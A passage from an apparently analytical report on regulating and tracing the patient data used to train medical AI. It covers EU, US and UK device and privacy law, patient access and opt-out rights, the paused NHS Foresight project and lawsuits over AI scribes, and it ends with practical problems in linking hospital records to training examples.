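The Commission could also narrow these duties before they take effect. The Omnibus requires it to specify, by 2 August 2027, which AI Act requirements it will limit because product law already gives equal or better protection. Orrick gives the deadline as 2028, but the date in the regulation is 2027. Device makers will presumably ask for as many limits as they can get, but their case is weak on training data because EU device law has little that could count as equivalent.

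### Device law and hospitals that build their own models

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation has applied since May 2021, so it already binds the detector's maker. It has no article on training data. Makers must develop software according to the state of the art, manage its risks, and verify and validate it. Their technical documentation must include the results of that testing, and they need clinical evidence that the device works. To judge all this, a notified body can ask how the developer chose its training data, but the regulation doesn't specify how detailed the answer must be.

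Manufacturers must keep the documentation for ten years after the last unit goes on the market, or 15 years for implants. This can be longer than the AI Act requires, because its ten years run from when the system itself goes on the market. National authorities can demand whatever they need to judge whether the device complies.

Article 5(5) of the regulation exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses in-house from most of these requirements, as long as it doesn't make them on an industrial scale or transfer them to another legal entity. The institution must have a suitable quality system, make a public declaration, and justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. Its documentation must let the authority understand the device's design and performance, but again the article doesn't mention individual training records.

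No notified body checks these devices, so under the test Taylor Wessing describes, they would also seem to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class. A hospital that trains a detector on its own X-rays has the fewest duties to document the data, even though it has both the names and the images and could link them more easily than any company. If the three invented hospitals pooled their X-rays and one gave the finished model to the other two, that hospital would lose the exemption, assuming the three are separate legal entities.

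### The dispute over where the EU regulates medical AI

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU's product-safety laws in two sections. AI in products under Section A, which includes medical devices, has to meet both the AI Act and the product law. For products under Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and the rest of its requirements have to be applied through the product law. In the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to move all the product laws to Section B, but Cuatrecasas reports that only machinery moved.

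The dispute is now over the device law itself. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, COM(2025) 1023, proposed simplifying device law and changing the list in Annex I. Taylor Wessing expects it to make device law the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. The Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal and added some changes. Medical devices remain in Section A for now, because Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a final text.

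*AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the device makers' association MedTech Europe, argues that device law already sets rigorous requirements for safety and performance, and that a second layer of rules adds paperwork without raising the standard and could delay patients' access to new technology. The Commission's proposal gives some support to the complaint about burden, describing compliance costs as often disproportionate, in a sector where about 90% of companies are small or medium-sized. The AI Act lets a device maker put the technical documentation for both laws in a single file, but a company with a dozen staff would still have to work out and meet two sets of requirements.

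The argument is weak for training data, though. A file could meet the device regulation's general software requirements without showing where the detector's training X-rays came from or why they were originally collected. If lawmakers want that information, a law has to require it explicitly.

TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, responded to the committee's vote by warning that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Both sides have a financial interest, since the association's members earn money from independent checks and device makers save money without them.

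Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, argues that moving device law to Section B would not change the requirements, because lawmakers would write them into the device regulations instead. It worries more about time, because notified bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act. It expects that process to begin in early 2027 at best, which leaves less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices. The Omnibus lets existing device bodies assess AI for 18 months under certain conditions, but by my count that period ends in January 2028, six months before the duties begin.

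I think Team-NB is mostly right that the substance would survive, but the machinery precedent suggests that some of it might not. The Omnibus requires the Commission to carry over to machinery the Act's core requirements, which include Articles 10 to 12, plus four other articles on quality systems, logs, monitoring and incidents. That list omits Article 18, on retention, and Article 74, on access to datasets. If device law followed the same pattern, losing Article 18 would matter little because the device regulation already has a ten-year retention rule, but the right to see the training data would have no obvious replacement. For anyone who wants to trace records, that right is the most important issue in the dispute, and neither side mentions it in its public case.

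### The United States and the United Kingdom

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no equivalent of Article 10. Its most detailed statement on training data is its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The draft recommends that companies applying to sell a device describe how they collected, cleaned, labelled and stored the data for development and testing, whom the data represent, and how they kept the two sets independent. FDA guidance only makes recommendations, even in final form, so finalizing the draft would not create a duty to list records, but a company that ignores it can expect questions from FDA's reviewers.

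The good machine learning practice principles are also voluntary. FDA published them in 2021 with the Canadian and British regulators, and an international forum of device regulators adopted a version in 2025. One principle is that training and test sets should be independent, and the sources of dependence to look for include the patient, the site and the way the data were acquired. This is the closest any of these regulators comes to naming the individual patient as the unit that matters in training data.

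Binding duties come from the FDA's quality-system rule, which since 2 February 2026 has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems. Makers of all but the simplest devices must keep a file on how they designed and developed each type, and FDA inspectors can examine it. They must keep quality records for the lifetime of the device and for at least two years after its release. The standard's traceability provisions cover the manufactured product, and they let the company define how far tracing goes within whatever other rules apply. A careful software company would include a training manifest in its design file, but the standard doesn't mention one.

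In December 2025 FDA announced that it would no longer always expect identifiable patient-level data when companies support an application with real-world evidence, meaning data from ordinary care, insurance claims or registries. The change, which applied first to devices, lets companies use large databases whose owners cannot or will not release each patient's details. It concerns the evidence a company sends to FDA, not the records it keeps on its own training data, but it weakens the idea that regulators are steadily demanding more detail on each patient.

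US health-IT rules cover some of the software that medical-device law doesn't. From January 2025, the federal office that certifies electronic health record systems required certified products to show users "source attributes" for the predictive tools their developers supply. These include the criteria for including people in the training data, how well the data represent different groups, and how relevant the data are to the place of use. The attributes describe the dataset as a whole, and a stand-alone X-ray detector would usually fall outside the rule. It does let clinicians see this information, whereas device files go to regulators. In December 2025 the same office proposed deleting the source attributes as part of a deregulation package, so a hospital would need to check whether the deletion has taken effect before relying on them.

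The United Kingdom regulates medical AI under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives and have no provisions specific to training data. Rules in force since June 2025 strengthened monitoring of devices after sale. That year the British regulator also set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Britain accepts many devices with EU certification, so EU documentation requirements may affect what British hospitals can obtain from vendors before any British rule does.

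### Whether regulators require sample-level provenance

The table below sets out the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | What the developer documents | Level | Who can see it | How long | Binding now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 and Annex IV | Origin, original purpose, selection, labelling, cleaning | Dataset | Notified bodies and national authorities | 10 years from market release | No, from 2 August 2028 |
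| AI Act, Article 12 | Events while the system is in use | Each event | Developer and hospital, and authorities on request | At least 6 months | No, from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 74 | Nothing further, but opens the datasets | Whole datasets | Device authorities | No duty to keep the datasets | Not usable for devices until August 2028 |
| EU device regulation | Software development, testing, clinical evidence | Not specified | Notified bodies and national authorities | 10 years from the last unit, 15 for implants | Yes |
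| EU in-house exemption | Justification, design and performance | Not specified | National authority, with a public declaration | No period for training data | Yes |
| FDA draft guidance of 2025 | Data collection, labelling, independence of test data | Dataset | FDA reviewers | None set | No, a recommendation |
| US quality-system rule | Design file and quality records | Not specified | FDA inspectors | Device lifetime, at least 2 years | Yes, since 2 February 2026 |
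| US health-IT source attributes | Inclusion criteria, representativeness, relevance | Dataset | Users of certified software | 10 years from certification | Since January 2025, with deletion proposed |

No row contains an express duty to record which individual patients or images a developer used for training, so it is wrong to say that regulators require sample-level provenance under current device law. Most of the rows that mention training data concern descriptions of the data, which a developer could write without keeping a list of individual patients or images.

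The claim is more reasonable for duties that need a list in practice, such as keeping test patients out of the training set. The developer needs consistent patient codes when it splits the data, but afterward it can delete them and report only that it split the data by patient.

The device regulation also requires makers to investigate serious incidents and correct faults. A manifest linked to hospital records would help them do this, but a maker could comply by warning hospitals, withdrawing the product or retraining it on better data, without finding the records responsible.

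The strongest case for tracing individual records comes from a duty to delete them. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the Omnibus added, lets developers use especially sensitive data to detect and correct bias when other data are not enough. Suppose the hypothetical developer obtains the ethnicity of its 60,000 patients to check whether the detector misses more pneumonias in some groups. It must pseudonymise the data, restrict and document access, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first. It can be sure of deleting every copy only if it knows where each one went.

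After this deletion, a later investigator could still read the developer's reasons for needing the data, which Article 4a requires it to record, but could not repeat the bias check on the same patients. A developer that keeps ethnicity in a separate table, joined to the images only by pseudonym, can delete that table and leave the training manifest intact.

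## Establishing what patients can ask about training

Device law lets developers decide whether to keep a list of patients, whereas privacy law focuses on the patient's rights. Suppose the woman whose two X-rays helped train the invented pneumonia detector writes to her hospital and asks, "Did anyone use my record to train this model, and can I stop it?" The answer depends on the country and on the legal route by which the images left the hospital. An American hospital can usually decline to tell her. A European hospital has to tell her more, but her rights weaken once the developer can no longer identify whose images it holds.

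### The American list of disclosures

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law that binds hospitals, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them, gives patients no general right to learn how an organisation used their records. The closest right is to an accounting of disclosures, a list of outsiders who received the patient's identifiable health information in the previous six years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Accounting of disclosures of protected health information* (2020) requires each entry to give the date, the recipient, a brief description of the information and the purpose. The hospital has 60 days to reply and can extend this once by 30 days. The first list in any 12 months is free.

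The woman could learn from an entry naming the developer that her X-rays went there, but not whether they were included in the training set or removed during data cleaning. She probably won't find such an entry, because the exceptions cover most of the ways a hospital would supply training data.

A hospital that trains a detector on its own X-rays has disclosed nothing, so it has nothing to list. HHS (2003), the US health department, took the same view of hospital staff who extract data from records for a public health report. The list also omits disclosures for "health care operations", which means running the hospital and includes quality improvement. A hospital that lets a vendor train on its records may classify the work that way. That classification is doubtful if the vendor then sells the improved product to other hospitals, but the patient won't see an entry she could dispute.

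Limited data sets are exempt too, provided the recipient signs an agreement on their use. These records omit names and other direct identifiers but can keep dates and postcodes. De-identified data fall outside the privacy rule, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security and Privacy* (2021). A hospital can send identifiable records to a contractor for de-identification even if it has no use for the result itself. The rule restricts the sale of identifiable health information, but a hospital could sell de-identified X-rays at a profit without telling the patients.

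Research is the main exception. An ethics or privacy board can let researchers use identifiable records without asking the patients, and the accounting covers those disclosures. But if a study involves 50 or more people, the hospital can give a general description of the study, its sponsor and its criteria for choosing records, and add that the patient's information "may or may not have been disclosed". With 60,000 patients, the woman should expect that answer. If her records were probably included, the hospital must help her contact the sponsor and the researcher, but HIPAA doesn't require either of them to tell her anything.

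| How the X-rays reached the training set | Does the accounting show it? | Can she stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital trained its own model, as part of its operations | No | She can ask, but the hospital need not agree |
| A vendor trained a model under a contract, as part of the hospital's operations | No | She can ask, but the hospital need not agree |
| The hospital shared a limited data set | No | No right to |
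| The hospital shared de-identified images | No | No right to |
| She signed an authorisation for research | No, because she signed it | Yes, for data not yet collected |
| A board waived authorisation for research | Yes, but often only as "may or may not" | No right to |

Congress tried to widen the list in 2009, when it told HHS to include disclosures for treatment, payment and operations that hospitals make through electronic records. HHS published a proposal in the Federal Register (2011), but in 2018 it announced plans to withdraw the proposal. The exception for operations is still in the 2020 text.

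HIPAA lets a hospital tell patients more about training than the law requires. The hospital can put a code on each de-identified image and keep the key, as long as it doesn't disclose the means of re-identification, which HIPAA treats as disclosing the health information itself. With the key and the developer's list of the codes used in training, it could tell a patient whether her images were included.

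### Revoking permission in the United States

A patient who signed an authorisation can revoke it at any time. According to HHS's *Can an individual revoke his or her Authorization?*, she must do so in writing, and the revocation takes effect only when the hospital receives it. It doesn't undo anything the hospital has already done in reliance on her signature. In research, according to HHS, this lets the hospital keep using and sharing data it already has, as far as the integrity of the study requires, but it can't add new data about her.

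Suppose she revokes her authorization a year after training, just before the developer starts on the second version. The hospital can't send her newest X-ray, and the first version stays as it is. It is harder to say whether her two old images can be used to train the second version. HHS's examples of uses needed to protect a study's integrity include accounting for her withdrawal, supporting an application to the FDA, investigating misconduct and reporting adverse events. They don't include starting a new training run, and dropping two images out of 120,000 would hardly damage a study. She could reasonably argue that the exception doesn't cover the new run, but that argument might not help her. If the developer is neither a health provider nor the hospital's contractor, HIPAA generally stops applying to the images once the developer has them, and only its agreement with the hospital limits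 what it does next.

People who enrol in federally funded research can also withdraw from it. Under 2010 HHS guidance, researchers can keep and analyse data collected before the withdrawal, even if it identifies the person, provided the analysis was part of the plan the ethics board approved. Researchers may agree to destroy the data on request, except in FDA-regulated trials, where data collected before withdrawal must stay in the database. These rules don't help a patient whose records went into a study under a waiver, since she never enrolled and may not know that the study exists.

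Going to court is also hard for patients. One patient sued the University of Chicago's hospital and Google over records the hospital had shared for research on predictive models. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2023 because he hadn't shown that the sharing harmed him.

### Access, objection and erasure in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to ask an organisation whether it processes their personal data and, if so, why and who has received the data. The organisation has a month to reply, or up to three for complex requests. In 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to the recipients' names in most circumstances. If the three invented hospitals were in the EU and had shared pseudonymised X-rays, the woman's hospital would normally have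 to name the developer.

The developer can still tell her very little. It has pseudonyms and images, and it can train a detector without knowing who anyone is. Under Article 11, an organisation in this position need not keep or obtain extra information merely to identify people who might exercise their rights. If the developer shows that it can't identify her, the rights to access and erasure don't apply unless she supplies something that lets it find her. She could get her pseudonym from the hospital and send it to the developer, but only if the hospital kept the key and the developer kept its list. A developer that deleted the list on the day of release can lawfully refuse her request. Article 11 is meant to stop organisations from hoarding identities, which is sensible for most data, but here it gives the fewest obligations to the developers with the worst provenance records.

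A later Court of Justice ruling may further weaken her position with the developer. In September 2025 the court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient that has no realistic means of identifying the people in them. A developer without the key could therefore argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to its copy. But the court assessed the duty to inform people about recipients of their data from the position of the organisation that collects the data, so the hospital would still have to tell her. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test of identifiability to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

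Whether a patient can stop the use of her records for training depends on the hospital's and the developer's legal basis for it. If they relied on her consent, she can withdraw it, but the training they did before that stays lawful. If they relied on the public interest or their own legitimate interests, she can object on grounds that relate to her situation, and they must stop unless they have compelling reasons to continue. An objection to scientific research fails if the work is necessary for a task in the public interest, and member states can further restrict the right to object to research.

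The right to erasure also has a research exception, for cases where deleting the data would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The GDPR leaves open how much of a company's product development counts as scientific research. Before training, a developer could hardly claim that deleting two images would do such damage. After training it has a stronger case, because fully honouring the request might mean retraining the model. A woman therefore has a much better chance of erasure if she asks before training, but she has no reason to ask then unless she has been told about the project.

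### When the model itself holds personal data

Her rights might apply to the detector as well as the images. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, that a trained model is not always anonymous. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain such data by querying it. The assessment must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

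The detector returns one number for each X-ray, so nobody is likely to extract the woman's image from it. But the board lists membership inference among the attacks that a regulator can expect a developer to have tested, and that attack worked well on one of Askari and Golnari's chest X-ray classifiers. The opinion sets no success rate at which a model stops being anonymous. A developer that claims its model is anonymous therefore needs test results and documentation. If it has neither, a regulator may find that the GDPR applies to the model.

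The opinion also covers unlawfully trained models. Regulators can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself. If the developer properly anonymises the model before anyone uses it, the GDPR doesn't govern its later use, and the original breach need not affect that use. The board explicitly left out the special rules for sensitive data such as health records, and the rules on using data for a new purpose. These two issues matter most for a hospital's X-rays, so the opinion is a weaker guide for medical AI than for chatbots.

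### Opt-outs in the European Union and England

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will give people a simpler way to refuse. National bodies will issue permits that let researchers and companies use health data inside secure computing environments for purposes that include training algorithms for medical devices. Anyone will be able to opt out at any time without giving a reason, and to change their mind later. These rules will apply from 26 March 2029, and from 2031 for some kinds of data, such as genetic data.

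The Article 71 opt-out blocks the use of a person's data only under permits issued after the person opts out. A permit can last ten years, with one extension of up to ten more. If the developer received its permit on 1 May 2030 and the woman opted out the next day, the developer could keep using her X-rays until 2040, and perhaps until 2050. Member states can also let certain public-interest projects override opt-outs, and the opt-out doesn't cover data that a hospital shares by private contract outside the permit system. As under Article 11, a hospital that no longer needs to know whose data it holds doesn't have to keep identities just to apply the opt-out.

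To check that a developer respected an opt-out, an auditor needs the patient's pseudonym, the date of the opt-out and the date of the permit.

England has had a national data opt-out since 2018, and roughly one person in 20 has used it. It stops the health service from using confidential patient information for research and planning, with exceptions such as legal requirements and studies the patient has agreed to join. It generally doesn't apply once the health service has removed identifying details from the data, so it would not keep de-identified X-rays out of a training set. Patients can register a separate opt-out with their general practitioner (GP), which keeps their GP record from leaving the practice for purposes other than care.

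### Foresight and the records of 57 million people

The largest test of these arrangements so far was an English model called Foresight. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built it to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the training data as de-identified records of about 57 million people, covering November 2018 to December 2023. The records contained over 10 billion events, or about 175 per person. There were more than 40,000 types of event, including admissions, diagnoses, procedures and medications. The data and the trained model stayed inside NHS England's secure environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing but had no access to either.

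Some of the data came from GP records that the health service had collected for Covid-19 research. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it had not known that they were being used to train an AI model. Its objection mattered because GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records. The college expressed concern about use of the data beyond its intended scope (RCGP, 2025). According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, the committee asked NHS England to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, who enforces British privacy law, and to stop processing the data while the facts were established. David Wrigley, a deputy chair of the association's GP committee, said it was unclear whether the project had followed the correct processes.

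NHS England agreed in early June 2025 to pause Foresight while its data protection officer reviewed the project. It told Digital Health News that the researchers had worked under a data sharing agreement, which a GP advisory group had reviewed, and that NHS staff checked all results before they left the secure environment (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). NHS England's project page, last edited on 14 July 2025, still described Foresight as paused and gave no restart date or result from the review.

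NHS England and the GPs' representatives disagreed about what the permission covered. NHS England presented Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes after the pandemic and listed uses beyond Covid-19 as a later step, so it evidently regarded the existing work as Covid research. The representatives saw an AI model trained on data that their members had supplied for a narrower purpose. Either side could argue its case from the agreement and the project plan, without looking up any individual patient's records.

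With sample-level tracing, a patient could have learned whether her GP record was used alongside her hospital admissions, and an auditor could have checked that nobody who had opted out in time was included. But 57 million people is close to the whole population of England, so almost any patient could have guessed that she was in the training data. Even a perfect log could not have shown whether a Covid agreement permitted the training. The GPs lacked a dataset-level description, given to them before training began, that named the data's source, its original purpose and its new one.

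Tracing would matter more if the review went against NHS England. To remove the GP data, the researchers would need to know which of the 10 billion events came from GPs. A source label on each event would be enough, because they would be removing all GP events rather than one person's.

### Lawsuits over recorded consultations

Some hospitals now use AI scribes, programs that record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. The vendor receives conversations that patients expected to stay private. OIPC BC, the privacy regulator of British Columbia, Canada, warns that a vendor may also use the information for its own purposes, including training its model or selling the information to third parties.

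In Ohio, a parent has sued Dayton Children's Hospital over its use of a scribe from the company Abridge, as Van Alstin reports in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. The parent alleges that recordings went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products, and that the hospital failed to get proper consent from parents for this. The parent's two children received care there, including mental health care, and the parent claims that nobody mentioned the recording. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

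Plaintiffs in a Pennsylvania class action make a different claim, that health-care providers' use of AI breaks the state's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*). The suit concerns Abridge, Allegheny Health Network and its parent, Highmark Health. Wiretapping law is mainly about whether the people in the room agreed to the recording, so the plaintiffs could win without proving that any recording was used to train a model.

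Plaintiffs use such laws partly because HIPAA doesn't let patients sue. In a note on a similar case in California, the law firm Alston & Bird warns hospitals that complying with HIPAA is not a complete defence, since wiretapping and state privacy statutes can require separate consent. Under HIPAA, the vendor may use identifiable recordings only as its contract with the hospital allows. If the contract also lets the vendor de-identify recordings and keep the de-identified copies, training on those copies could be lawful under HIPAA, though a parent might never see that clause.

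If the Dayton case reaches the evidence stage, the court will probably want to know which recordings Abridge kept and what it did with them. A manifest for each product version could support the family's allegation or clear the company. A company without one would have to rely on its policies and its engineers' memories.

A patient may not even be able to get the recording. In August 2026 a trial court in Washington state ruled against Gail Raphael, who wanted the audio of a telehealth visit at which her doctor had withdrawn from treating her. According to Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, the judge found that helping a doctor write up a visit is an administrative purpose, and state law exempts information that a provider compiles and uses solely for such purposes. The American Medical Association, which published Henry's article, had filed a brief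 opposing Raphael that compared the recording to dictation or handwritten notes.

The case was about access and didn't address training, and a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. But the exemption depends on the word "solely". If a vendor also used the audio to improve its product, a patient could argue that the recording also had a commercial purpose and no longer qualified. The comparison with handwritten notes would also be weaker, because taking notes by hand doesn't improve a vendor's product.

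### Whether patients should have a right to know

Supporters of a legal right to know often appeal to autonomy, the idea that people should control what others do with information about them. There is also a medical reason, because the bias Knolle and colleagues found towards a patient's earlier state matters to both the patient and her doctor. Patients also can't exercise their right to object to a project they have never heard of.

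When HHS consulted on the accounting of disclosures in 2010, many hospitals and insurers reported that they had received few or no requests for one. Opponents can argue that this shows a lack of interest, but patients may also not know the list exists, and the list leaves out most of what they might want to know. Cost is a more serious objection, and so is privacy, because an organisation has to keep a link to the patient to answer her.

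Another worry is that rights of this kind will make models worse. If people from some groups refuse more often than others, the training data will represent them poorly, and a project partner quoted on the Foresight page argues that AI has to learn from data that represent everyone. This is a fair objection to a right to stop but a weak one to a right to know, because telling the woman that her X-rays were in the training set doesn't remove them.

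Surveys suggest that people care a great deal about who receives their data. In a British survey published by Aggarwal and colleagues in 2021, about three-quarters of 408 people were comfortable sharing health data with the health service for AI work, but only about a quarter were comfortable sharing it with technology companies. Mello and colleagues found in 2018 that, of 771 people who had taken part in clinical trials, 93% were likely to let university scientists use their data and 82% were likely to let scientists at for-profit companies do so. These people had already volunteered for research, which probably explains much of their greater willingness.

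Nong and Platt reported in 2025 that about two-thirds of 2,039 American adults had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. None of the three surveys asked people whether they would want to know that a particular model was trained on their record, so the evidence that they would is indirect. The results do suggest that the most useful part of an answer is the recipient's name, which is also the part American hospitals can most easily leave out.

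On balance, patients should have a narrow right to know. A hospital that exports records for training could be required to keep its re-identification key, name the developer, and tell any patient who asks whether her records were exported and whether the developer used them. The duty should apply only to new exports, because extending it to old ones would mean re-identifying people whom hospitals had promised not to re-identify.

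A right to stop records from being used in training needs advance notice and a deadline, because leaving the woman's records out takes almost no work before the export but may require a full retraining afterwards. For older exports whose keys no longer exist, a hospital could still tell her which developers received chest X-rays from the year of her visit, and that it doesn't know whether hers were among them.

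## Keeping the link between a hospital record and a training example

A hospital can keep the key that links patient numbers to pseudonyms and still be unable to tell a patient whether a developer used her X-rays. The link fails if the hospital has given one person two numbers, if a number changes, or if the developer drops the pseudonym while converting the files. These problems are listed below in roughly the order a data team meets them, and most are easier to prevent before the export than to repair afterward.

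### Patient numbers and records that change

The first problem is duplicate patient numbers. If a clerk can't find the woman with the cough in the system, perhaps because she has changed her surname, the clerk creates a second number for her. According to *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, duplicates make up about 5% to 10% of hospital electronic records, and mistakes at registration cause up to 92% of them. At that rate, 3,000 to 6,000 of the invented detector's 60,000 patient numbers would be duplicates. The woman's X-rays would then reach the developer under two pseudonyms, and a search for one of them would find only some of her images.

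Hospitals can reduce duplicate records. Longmont United Hospital in the United States cut its duplicates from 7% to 2% after it began identifying patients by the veins in their palms, according to *Training and tools can stop duplicate medical records*. The article puts the average cost of resolving one duplicate at $100, so resolving 3,000 would cost $300,000, which few hospitals would spend on one training set.

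Merging duplicate records can also break the link, because staff usually keep one patient number and retire the other. If the developer's manifest contains the pseudonym for the retired number, a search under the surviving number finds nothing. The hospital therefore needs a merge history that shows which number was retired, which was kept and when. Writing one patient's data over another's is a worse error, and it leaves two people's images under one pseudonym. If each examination also has its own identifier, the hospital can move a misfiled X-ray to the right person without affecting the other images.

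Records also change after the export. Suppose a radiologist corrects the woman's report three weeks after the hospital sends out her X-rays. The hospital's system now has "pneumonia" and the training set still has "no pneumonia", even though the copy was accurate. An investigator who compares them a year later can't tell a late correction from a copying error. Rerunning the original search won't help, because records have been added and changed since. The team should save the time of the extraction, the exact search, and a version number or hash for each report it copied.

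De-identification blacks out text in an image and shrinking changes its pixels, so the archive file, the de-identified copy and the training image all have different hashes. The hospital can keep the hashes of the archive file and the de-identified copy, while the developer keeps those of the de-identified copy and the training image. The hash they both hold then links the training image to the archive file.

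### From records to training examples

One image can produce many examples. Developers often crop or tilt an X-ray slightly differently each time they use it in training, so 30 epochs could involve 30 versions of the woman's front view. They don't need to store all 30, because they can recreate them from the original image's identifier, the program version and the settings for the random changes.

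The reverse case is harder, because one example can draw on many records. Luo (2021), in *A Roadmap for Automating Lineage Tracing*, considers a model that predicts asthma emergencies partly from the number of asthma-related emergency visits in the past 12 months. In an example based on real records from the University of Washington, that number is 2, but the main diagnoses for the two visits are a viral infection and a fainting episode, and asthma is only a secondary code. A patient may have more than 100 encounters with the health system in a year, so finding the right two by hand is slow. Luo proposes software that traces the number back to the rows that produced it. The aim was to help doctors understand a prediction, but the same method would work for training data.

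A list of those two visits still isn't enough to account for the number, which is 2 only because no other visit has an asthma code. If a clerk later adds asthma to a third visit, the correct number becomes 3, but the team can't see this from the list because the third visit isn't on it. The team therefore has to keep the calculation and the date it was run, as well as the list.

Labels are often added last and change most. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* that doctors frequently disagree about them. If a developer rereads the woman's X-rays and overwrites the old label, anyone who looks later will find "pneumonia" and wrongly conclude that the first version of the detector was trained on the correct label. To prevent this, developers can keep labels in their own table and add a row for each revision, with the date and the person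 or software responsible. The woman's two images share one report, so a corrected report should produce two new rows.

### Several hospitals, copied datasets and vendors without keys

Each hospital issues its own patient numbers, so a person who visits two hospitals looks like two people in the pooled data. *A process to deduplicate individuals for regional chronic disease prevalence estimates* measured this overlap in two neighbouring Colorado health systems, which together saw 218,437 children in 2017. Of these, 7,628 (3.5%) went to both. The researchers found them through shared identifiers from a health information exchange, a service that lets hospitals swap records. Counting these children once instead of twice did not measurably change estimates of how common diabetes was, but without the link, a parent who asked for all of one child's records could receive only some of them.

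Hospitals without shared identifiers can match patients by using software to hash identifying details into codes called tokens, as the American research network PCORnet does. *Assessing the impact of privacy-preserving record linkage on record overlap* describes how one team compared the tokens from every site and built an index of which records belonged to the same person. It then passed the index, without the tokens, to another team that analysed the clinical data. Matched records can still contain different values, which the network's procedure in *Establishing a framework for privacy-preserving record linkage* keeps when it consolidates the records.

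Public datasets lose their links to hospital records when people copy them. Someone who uploads a copy to Kaggle may rename the files, convert them to another format or leave out the column of patient numbers. Conversion also changes the files' hashes, so they no longer match the originals. A developer should download from the original source where possible, note the version and keep its identifiers. If a copy has no identifiers, comparing shrunken images pixel by pixel would catch many duplicates.

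A vendor normally receives files with codes but, by design, no key. Keeping the codes lets the vendor ask the hospital what the follow-up scan for image 417 showed without learning who the patient is, and the hospital can send corrections the same way. This link is lost if the vendor's software reads the pixels into one large array without the codes. The contract should oblige the hospital to answer such questions for as long as the model is in use.

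### De-identification in American and European law

HIPAA offers two methods of de-identification. The first, Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, medical record numbers, places smaller than a state (except the first three digits of most ZIP codes) and every part of a date except the year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains. The method is easy to check, but it removes useful information. If the woman had two chest X-rays in one year, the developer couldn't tell which came first.

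Expert determination is more flexible. A qualified person decides that the risk that the expected recipient could identify anyone is "very small", and documents the analysis. HHS sets no number for "very small", because the risk depends on what else the recipient can look up. It cites estimates that birth date, sex and five-digit postcode single out more than half of US residents, while birth year, sex and three-digit postcode single out about 0.04%. Some experts put an expiry date on their decision, since new data sources can make identification easier.

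Under either de-identification method, the hospital can keep the link, because HIPAA lets it assign each record a re-identification code. The code can be a random number, but it can't be derived from information about the patient.

Lewis Silkin's *Pseudonymisation* (2025) describes pseudonymisation under the GDPR as transforming data so that nobody can attribute them to a person without extra information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. The European Data Protection Board gives a lookup table and a secret key as examples of that information (guidelines summarised in EDPB (2025)). A hospital covered by HIPAA that de-identifies its X-rays puts them outside the privacy rule even if it keeps the key. In Europe, data that someone can still attribute to a person with the extra information remain personal data, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and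 provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025).

A 2025 court ruling held that pseudonymised data may not be personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone, so the harder question now is for whom coded patient records remain personal. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) applies the ruling to a hospital that sends such records to an independent research institute. Whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on the institute's own means of identifying people. If the recipient works on the hospital's behalf, the test is instead whether the hospital can identify people, and the records are personal data for both. A vendor that processes X-rays under the hospital's instructions therefore couldn't call them anonymous, but a vendor that trains its own product on them might be able to.

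The draft also warns that a contractual ban on re-identification doesn't count as a legal prohibition. Contract terms can support technical protection but not replace it. The board set a feedback period of 8 July to 30 October 2026, so the final wording may differ.

Grouping a patient's records under one pseudonym makes her easier to identify, even if the pseudonym itself is good. The draft treats everything known to concern one person as a single record, and considers detailed records easier to identify. An auditor needs all the woman's images grouped this way to check for patient overlap, but the grouping also gives a thief more to recognise her by. ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation* describes a partial remedy, using different pseudonyms inside and outside the organisation. A hospital could go further and use a different set for each vendor. A leak at one vendor would then be less useful to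 someone holding another's data, but no one without the keys could check whether the two vendors had the same patients.

### Why a plain hash doesn't hide a patient number

Teams often make pseudonyms by hashing the patient number with a standard function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a 256-bit code. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse SHA-256, but a thief can still recover the patient numbers by hashing every possible number and comparing the results with the pseudonyms.

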